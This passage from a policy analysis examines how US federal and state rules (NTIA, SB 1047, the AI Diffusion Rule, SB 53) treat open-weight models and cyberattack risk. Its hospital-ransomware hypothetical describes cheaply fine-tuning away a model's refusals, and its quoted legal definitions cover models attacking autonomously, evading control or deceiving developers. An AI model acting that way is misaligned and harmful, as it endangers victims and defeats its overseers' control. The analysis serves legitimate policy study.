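| Local shop or internet | Any measure | Any measure | Any measure | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any measure | Any measure | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any measure | Any measure | Models or materials | None |
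| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | None | None |

NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and left real thresholds to subject experts. The question about training would also apply to hacking, where attackers range from beginners to professionals, but the question about materials would not, since an attacker needs little more than a computer. A cyber version might include the question of how quickly the likely victims install security patches. Officials would also have fewer alternatives, because there is no supplier of dangerous materials to regulate.

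In the final step, officials would either limit access to models or take other measures, such as making likely targets more resilient. NTIA wanted officials to consider restrictions only once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Possible restrictions ranged from a complete ban on public access to a rule allowing only hosted use. The government might also require hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms.

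### What commenters and other groups said

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) had asked for better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and for the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA took up something like the first request and put off the second. Anthony Barrett, another commenter, wanted developers to give limited access first and publish weights only once they were confident they could manage the risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the government to prepare export controls in case biological risks became serious, but did not call for imposing them immediately. Its position was closer to NTIA's than the label "pro-restriction" suggests.

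On the other side, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, recalled earlier disputes over encryption and argued that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing risk. The software company Databricks wanted developers to be free to publish the weights of even the most advanced models.

In its May 2024 comment, CISA also favoured openness. It saw "significant value" in open models for strengthening cybersecurity, and NTIA quotes its view that responsibly developed open models are probably less prone to harm and misuse overall than models the public cannot audit. CISA distinguished harms that a model's user intends from harms no user wants, such as a security hole in a model that a power company relies on. Its argument is most convincing for unwanted flaws, because outsiders can find them by inspecting the model, but inspection does much less to stop someone who has downloaded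 a model to attack with it.

Groups that had supported openness welcomed the report. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) praised the report's account of how open models benefit public safety and competition. IBM told Nextgov that it was pleased with the report (*NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the approach consistent with sound cybersecurity policy and noted that NTIA had set a fairly high standard for any future restriction.

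### What "insufficient evidence" meant

NTIA concluded that the evidence could not establish that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. Supporters tended to make this conclusion sound firmer. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said NTIA had correctly found that many of the supposed justifications for restriction lacked concrete evidence. Nextgov reported that NTIA had found the weights "should be publicly available".

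NTIA mostly lacked evidence on cyber risk. It cited no study comparing people hacking with and without an open model, and no count of attacks in which criminals had used one. Its only evidence of criminal use was a single news report. Its arguments about free tools and attackers' incentives gave some reason to expect low risk, but after making them it called the size of the risk "uncertain". It came close to claiming evidence of low risk only for CBRN weapons, and there it referred only to current models.

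The difference between evidence of low risk and a lack of evidence hardly mattered for the immediate decision, because NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restriction. It mattered more for how long the advice would remain sound. Evidence of low risk would have justified leaving open models unrestricted until something changed, but a lack of evidence justifies waiting only if someone is gathering more. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

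### After the change of administration

President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order in January 2025. His administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and called for an "AI evaluations ecosystem". The plan was consistent with NTIA's support for openness and at least some of its interest in testing. It is unclear whether any agency maintained the risk indicators, thresholds and runway measurements that NTIA had recommended.

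In 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but excluded open models, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. Testing those models could still provide the early warning NTIA wanted. But NTIA had also proposed testing some models before developers published their weights, and making the results public where possible. The White House did not plan to publish even the framework. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration might add open models later.

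## California's SB 1047 and its definition of critical harm

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing very large AI models, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Both houses passed it at the end of August, a month after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

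Every version of the bill included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the criteria attached to that language kept changing. The legislation tracker Plural Policy lists eight amended versions by 3 July. FastDemocracy's page on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, records more amendments on 19 and 22 August.

### How the cyber wording changed

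As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was, roughly, one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the federal executive order. The listed cyber harm was at least $500 million of "damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The others were mass casualties from CBRN weapons, $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person, and threats of comparable severity.

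The words about difficulty made this a test of marginal risk. Its baseline was unusual because it excluded every covered model but included everything else, such as free hacking tools, the web and smaller AI models. NTIA, by contrast, wanted to compare an open model with closed models and with open models already in circulation. Under Wiener's wording, a developer could not have defended a release by pointing to another covered model that was just as dangerous. This would have avoided the "boiling frog" problem among the largest models, though a dangerous smaller model would still have raised the baseline.

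The February text also counted abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. The executive order likewise counted abilities gained through modification.

The spring amendments mainly changed the procedure and left the cyber item the same. The February bill required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning they could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

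The larger change came in an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It proposed dropping "hazardous capability" and writing the whole bill around "critical harm", which until then had only been a label for the items on the list. The committee also removed the words about difficulty because it thought they could exclude too many harms. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

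Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore excluded harms resulting from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". It called this solution imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, narrowed the cyberattack item and closed the gap the committee had noticed.

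| Version | Cyber harm | What the version left out |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | At least $500 million of "damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure via a single incident or multiple related incidents" | Harms not "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" |
| Assembly committee, 18 June | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage "resulting from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", in one incident or several related ones | Harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" |
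| Enrolled, late August | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them | Harms from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives |

The June wording was probably the broadest of the three. Under it, an expensive attack could count as critical harm if a model had "enabled" it in almost any way, even just by writing a convincing phishing email. The August text required the model to have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. It also changed "caused or enabled" to "caused or materially enabled", so a trivial contribution would not have been enough. The final wording is less clear about a model that only wrote the exploit. Working code is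 precise, but it instructs a computer, and a court would have had to decide whether it also counted as instructions for conducting an attack.

The two later exclusions also differed from the February test because they depended on whether information was public, not on how hard the harm would be to cause without a covered model. A skilled gang may be able to carry out an attack without any AI, and a beginner may be unable to use a technique described in full on the web. A model that carries out the attack for the beginner adds a lot of danger without revealing anything new, and the exclusion for public information would probably not have protected its developer.

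The enrolled text also excluded two other kinds of harm. The first was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. The second was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

Autonomous crime remained a separate item. In the August version, it covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct also had to cause death, serious injury or loss of property, and had to be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Because this item did not mention critical infrastructure, it could also cover cyberattacks on other targets. For example, a model that hacked a clothing chain on its own and caused $500 million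 of damage could have met this item but not the cyber item.

### Which models the bill covered

The February bill also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, whatever their size. By June, Wiener had replaced this with a cost condition. In the final text, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the extra training used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

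According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. The bill was therefore aimed at future models, and the open models that Fang and colleagues had tested were far below its threshold. Wiener defended a threshold based on computing power by arguing that average performance rises predictably with it, although performance on any one task is less predictable. That makes the threshold a weaker guide to cyber risk, which depends on a particular set of skills. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than larger ones.

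From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, but it could not have changed the $100 million figure. The committee acknowledged that if training with 10²⁶ operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature would have to amend the law.

### What developers would have had to do

The enrolled bill imposed duties at each stage of a model's life.

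1. Before training a covered model, its developer had to protect it against theft and unsafe modification, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. The protocol had to include a testing procedure that considered what others might do to the model after training.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.
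3. The developer could not make the model available for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
4. After release, the developer had to reassess its safeguards every year, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor annually.

The third duty restricted distribution. The February text also told developers not to begin training if an unreasonable risk remained, but the June amendments removed that rule. They also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a plain prohibition, because the committee thought "refrain" arguably required only that a developer try not to release it.

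Under the bill, developers would have decided for themselves whether the prohibition applied to a model, without needing a licence or official approval before release. The attorney general could have sued developers who got it wrong.

The standard of conduct also changed. In June, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. By August, developers had to take "reasonable care", a concept from negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol and risk assessment, whether the developer had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last factor could have reintroduced a comparison with rival models, because a developer who did as much as its competitors would have had a better defence.

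For a first violation, the bill capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. The penalty applied only where a violation had caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

### Publishing weights under the bill

The bill applied the same wording to open and closed models and did not ban publishing weights. In practice, it would still have treated them differently, because developers could take safeguards into account when testing a model. The developer of a closed model could have counted its filters and monitoring, whereas a developer publishing weights could have counted only safeguards likely to survive a download and deliberate tampering. For the same model with strong hacking abilities, a closed release might have been lawful and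 an open one unlawful.

The shutdown requirement was the most disputed part of the bill. The February version defined shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not say which person, so it could be read to include everyone who had downloaded the model, and a publisher of open weights cannot switch off those copies. The final text limited the duty to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it did not cover downloaded copies.

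The bill would also have required cloud companies to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run models. This might have stopped a copy running on a very large rented cluster, but it would not have affected one on a criminal's own machines.

However, the developer remained responsible for foreseeable misuse of copies it could not shut down. The prohibition on release covered the risk from a "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Responsibility passed to someone who fine-tuned the model only if that person crossed the fine-tuning threshold. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability under it to users, so a developer could not have used an open model's licence to transfer that liability.

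The definition of a derivative probably contained a drafting mistake. It included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, which is the usual way to strip a model's refusals. The June version of this clause had no cost condition, and the drafters presumably meant copies that cost $10 million or less. A cheaply fine-tuned copy would still have counted as a derivative if an attacker connected it to hacking software.

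Even with the definition repaired, the Assembly committee doubted that developers could comply with the fine-tuning rule. It required them to guarantee that a model would stay safe after further training with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee's answer was to let the state adjust the threshold as evidence accumulated, but this would not have told developers how to make an open model safe in the meantime.

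### A ransomware attack on hospitals

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a company had released an open-weight model in 2026 that took 2×10²⁶ operations and $150 million of computing to train. A criminal gang downloads the weights, spends $500 on extra training that removes the model's refusals, and connects it to hacking tools. The gang then breaks into a chain of California hospitals and encrypts their records. The hospitals cancel surgeries, divert ambulances and rebuild their systems. Nobody dies, but the damage comes to $600 million.

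The model is large and expensive enough for the bill to cover it. A hospital chain would probably count as critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would be "debilitating" to security, public health or safety in the state. The damage exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill did not define damage, so the total might fall below the threshold if a court refused to count the hospitals' lost income.

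Whether the attack was a critical harm would then depend on what the model did. The February version applied to a model's capability before any attack, so the table gives the likely result if this attack were used as evidence of that capability.

| What the model contributed | February text | June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke in by itself through a flaw nobody had reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
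| It broke in by itself, but the gang could have done the same with free tools | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| It gave the gang a detailed plan that was not available elsewhere | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| It wrote the phishing emails and the gang did the rest | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| It repeated instructions that anyone could find online | Probably not | No | No |

Removing the February comparison mattered most in the second row. There, the open release added little to the gang's abilities, so its marginal risk for this attack was low. The harm would probably still have counted under the enrolled text, because the model conducted the attack.

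To hold the company liable for a critical harm, the attorney general would have had to show that it had broken one of its duties. The company would have had a reasonable defence if it had tested copies of the model with the refusals removed, let outside experts try to hack with them, and found that the copies failed at realistic intrusions. If the tests had shown that a $500 modification made the model competent at such intrusions, publishing it would have been hard to defend.

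The largest civil penalty for a first violation would have been $15 million, a fortieth of the damage, so a claim for damages would have been a greater threat to the company. The gang's fine-tuning was too small to make it a "developer" under the bill, but ordinary criminal law would have applied to it. The company could have shut down the copies it controlled, but not the gang's.

Cyberattacks carried out without AI have caused losses both below and above the bill's $500 million threshold. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through England's National Health Service using a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The UK's health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million, or about $120 million. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, by using stolen login details on a remote-access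 portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for the year at about $3 billion.

The threshold was therefore high but reachable. An attack that disrupted hospitals across a country could fall well below it, while an attack on a single company that many hospitals depended on could cause losses of six times the threshold. The loss depended heavily on the victim, and a developer testing a model before release cannot know who the victim will be.

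The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, supported the bill but made a similar objection. Its comments appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The institute called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and very difficult to assess in preliminary testing. It wanted developers to address any capability for attacking critical infrastructure, whatever the likely damage. That rule would have been easier to test against, but it would have covered many more models, including those useful to defenders. The $500 million threshold stayed in the bill.

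### The evidence before the legislature

Neither the Senate nor the Assembly committee analysis cites a study of AI and cyberattacks. The British cyber agency's forecast and Fang and colleagues' first experiment were public by the April hearing, and their second experiment by the June one. Both sides could have used this evidence, since GPT-4's successes supported the worry about more capable models and the open models' failures supported the view that existing open releases had added little risk.

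The Senate and Assembly analyses relied mostly on warnings from prominent people. Both quote the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement likening the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Senate analysis adds endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The Assembly analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public. These documents show that serious people were worried about AI in general, but they contain little evidence about how likely a model was to cause $500 million of damage through hacking.

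Wiener told the Senate committee that safety testing suggested current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, cited the testing group METR, which had said it was no longer obvious that models beyond GPT-4 could not replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This was about the closest the analyses came to technical evidence, and it did not specifically concern cyberattacks.

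Both committees also quoted the Center for a New American Security, which argued that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean regulating too late. NTIA faced a similar lack of evidence in July and recommended monitoring. Part of the difference is that NTIA was considering restrictions on models that already existed or might soon appear, while the bill covered only models larger than any then known. NTIA also wanted evidence to accumulate before the government restricted anything, whereas SB 1047 would have had developers produce the evidence and withhold a model if the results were bad enough.

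The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to this reliance on future danger, accusing the bill of forcing developers into "speculative fiction". The Senate committee replied by citing public warnings from industry leaders. Those warnings showed that serious people believed in the danger, but evidence on hacking was still missing.

### The dispute over open models

Meta, which published the open-weight Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in *Fortune* in August. She also warned that the shutdown requirement would make people reluctant to build on open models that might be switched off, and that this would hurt university researchers who depend on such models.

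Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, thought legislators should regulate harmful uses and leave the general technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a kitchen blender or a guided bomb. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the whole debate as raising the same question of whether to blame an AI model or its user for a harm.

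Holding the user responsible works well when the police can find and punish the user. Ransomware gangs often operate from countries that will not extradite them, so the developer may be the only party California can hold responsible. But the developer of an open model cannot see or stop the gang. The developer's only useful precautions are to make the model less dangerous before release or not to release it, and open developers feared having to do this. Ng's motor comparison is also weaker for a model that can find a target's flaws and carry out the attack itself, because the model supplies much of the skill that a bomb-maker would have to bring.

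The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. They generally answered critics by saying that the bill affected only a handful of companies training the most expensive models. Wiener said that the vast majority of start-ups would have "zero new duties". That was true of their direct obligations, but many start-ups and universities build on models that large companies publish, and they would have been worse off if those companies had stopped publishing them.

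Several amendments responded to specific complaints. In June, the Assembly committee addressed the shutdown complaint, assuring open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". It also removed the limited duty exemption after the Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to judge a model's safety before the model existed. The board overseeing the rules would have included a member of the open-source community and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

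Wiener made further changes in August. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described them as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry. According to the campaign site's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they limited civil penalties for violations that had not caused harm. The final text also omitted the proposed state division that would have supervised developers and the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Under the $10 million condition, people who spent less than that on fine-tuning a model would not become responsible for it.

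One dissatisfied critic, quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), said the bill seemed intended to "freeze open source AI development at the 2024 level". This overstated the effect, since developers could still have published a larger model if its risk was reasonable. The complaint more accurately predicted what cautious company lawyers would advise, because there was no agreed way to measure the risk and a release could not be undone.

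The amendments resolved the shutdown problem but left the objection about liability largely in place. Exempting publishers of weights from responsibility for modified copies would have removed most of the bill's effect on open models, since an attacker is likely to modify the model first. Redrafting could not settle this disagreement between supporters and opponents, because only people who expected large open models to become capable of attacks on this scale had reason to accept some lost releases.

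Senate support for the bill shrank as the dispute went on. The Senate first passed it in May by 32 votes to 1 (CalMatters, 2024), and the final vote on the amended text was 30 to 9 (FastDemocracy).

### The governor's veto

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. But he wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting.

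Newsom said he would not accept a solution unless it was informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and to his administration's study of threats to California's critical infrastructure. He did not say what finding would have justified the bill.

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned threats to critical infrastructure but did not discuss cyberattacks, the bill's definition of critical harm, or open-weight models, so he did not reject the idea that cyber risk could justify restricting a model's release. His criticism of the size threshold does apply to cyber risk, since a smaller model trained for hacking could be more useful to a criminal than a huge general one. But addressing that criticism would have meant covering smaller models too, including many of the open models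 whose developers had opposed the bill. In 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

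## US rules after the veto: export controls and state laws

On 13 January 2025, three and a half months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but it did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that require the developers of the largest models to provide information but let them decide whether to release a model.

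### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips, but it also covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, chose computing power because it considered this a reasonable proxy for performance. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau did not think any existing model met the criteria.

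Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination. The bureau would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 favoured places, such as the United Kingdom, Japan or Taiwan. Under an exception, companies based in those places or in the United States could send weights to most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions, but not to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered closed weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with US technology.

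The licence requirement applied to the file containing the weights. The rule added no restrictions on foreign customers using the model through an app or a programming interface. The bureau worried mainly about theft and diversion, because someone holding the weights could remove the safeguards more easily and keep the model permanently.

### Offensive cyber operations in the rule

The bureau wrote that AI models could "support powerful offensive cyber operations", citing a February 2024 threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It listed this danger alongside military uses, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Later it warned that people with access to the weights might "develop AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks".

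The bureau gave more support for its concern about chemical and biological weapons than for its concern about cyber risk. It explained how a model could help non-experts by supplying protocols and troubleshooting advice, and cited a Department of Homeland Security report. It gave no comparable explanation for cyber risk, relying on the intelligence assessment and on government experts' agreement that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to threatening activities in general.

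The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went further, claiming that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it made in the United States, for offensive cyber operations and other purposes. That fits what OpenAI had told NTIA about state-linked groups using GPT-4, but those groups had used OpenAI's hosted models, and the rule did not restrict access to hosted models.

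### Why published weights were exempt

The bureau exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. It also found that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The benefits it listed included research by small groups on defences against AI risks "such as cyberattacks". Publication also let governments and independent researchers study the models' dangers.

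The bureau cited NTIA's report in support but went further. NTIA had found insufficient evidence to justify restrictions, while the bureau said that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, without quantifying either. It promised that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider action if the risks grew.

The bureau's argument for controlling closed weights also applies to the open weights it exempted. It wanted to deny licences by default because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and further copying would then be difficult to stop. Publishing the weights has the same effects without any theft. The exemption therefore made sense only while open models stayed well behind closed ones, and NTIA had told officials to monitor that gap.

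Under the rule's marginal-risk test, a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open model, since nobody would then have a reason to steal it. For example, a US company would have needed a licence to send a closed model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations to a firm based in India, and the bureau would probably have refused. If another developer then published the weights of a better model, the licence requirement would have disappeared, although the closed model was no less dangerous than before. The company could also have avoided the requirement by publishing its own weights, which would have given them to the Indian firm and everyone else.

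Each stronger open release would have raised the level below which closed weights could be exported freely, gradually loosening the control. The comparison between open and closed models used a combined score on common benchmarks, so a closed model that was unusually good at hacking but ordinary at everything else could have escaped control.

The rule also didn't cover a fine-tuned version of an open model that was kept private, if the extra training was small enough. The bureau's explanation put the limit at 2×10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher, while WilmerHale gives 10²⁵ operations or 10%. Training an open model to write exploits would probably have stayed far below either limit.

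### The end of the rule and the AI Action Plan

Two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), objected that the requirements would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier. None of these objections concerned whether stolen weights could help attackers.

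The announcement didn't repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had only begun to withdraw it. The bureau completed the withdrawal with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule deleted the control on model weights. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the replacement targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Commerce had already used export powers against particular closed models in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a licence demand.

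America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards, and for NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. The plan also said that the most powerful systems might soon create national security risks, including cyberattacks, and proposed that the government evaluate those systems. It did not propose withholding the weights of models found to pose such risks.

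The Biden and Trump administrations both left published weights unrestricted but differed over closed ones. Biden's officials considered openness acceptable on the evidence at the time, while Trump's officials aimed to promote it in the Action Plan.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 drew on a report that Newsom commissioned from a group of experts after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047 for its likely effect on open models, co-led the group.

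*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) said evidence had grown since its March draft that models could help novices with CBRN weapons and that developers could lose control of their models. That statement did not cover cyberattacks. The report also warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", which Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes to criticize SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

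SB 53 relies on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it in *SB 53* (2025) as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 53 and SB 1047.

The law uses the term "catastrophic risk". The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from one incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

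- gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words about human oversight come before both the cyberattack and the list of crimes, so they limit both. A cyberattack therefore counts under this item only if the model carries it out without meaningful human involvement. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises it as "autonomous cyberattack", and Goodwin's law firm alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the same interpretation. Other cyberattacks might count under the last item if the model had escaped its developer's or user's control.

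This leaves out attacks in which a person uses a model to harm somebody, which the debate over open weights has mostly been about. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. Under SB 53, helping a person counts for CBRN weapons but not for hacking. In the attack disclosed in November 2025, the intruder still made the critical decisions, so a court might well find meaningful human oversight, though the law doesn't define how much oversight is meaningful.

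The distinction is defensible because expert help with a pathogen weapon has few innocent uses, while help with hacking has many. This argument is weaker for an open model that turns a beginner into a competent intruder.

In other ways SB 53 is broader than its predecessor. It has no critical-infrastructure condition, so an autonomous attack on any target can count. It excludes information that people can already find in "substantially similar form", but only from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's model would have provided the same information. The exclusion matters little for cyberattacks because the item on cyberattacks concerns what a model does.

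The law also excludes losses in share value, so a fall in a company's stock price after a cyberattack would not count towards the $1 billion.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold need only publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and any restrictions on it.

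Every developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. An autonomous intrusion that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage would probably be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls. Publishers of open models will rarely learn of such incidents, but members of the public can also report them.

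Publishing weights counts as deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to others for uses that include "modification" and "copying". A developer that releases weights must therefore publish the same documents as one that sells access to a closed model. Once the developer has published them, the law doesn't stop the release, even if the developer's own assessment found a serious risk.

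Large developers' duty to follow their own frameworks could still limit releases indirectly. A company that had promised to withhold the weights of models above some level of hacking ability could break the law by publishing them. But the state does not require such a promise, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The hospital ransomware case used to test SB 1047 would not qualify under SB 53, because nobody died and the $600 million loss is below the law's $1 billion threshold. The attack would probably be excluded anyway because a gang directed it. Even if it had qualified, the company could lawfully have published the weights after making the required disclosures, and the maximum civil penalty for breaching its duties would have been $1 million.

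### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have restricted distribution by barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December under an agreement to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act dropped the ban. Some older summaries, such as the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, describe the bill before its amendment.

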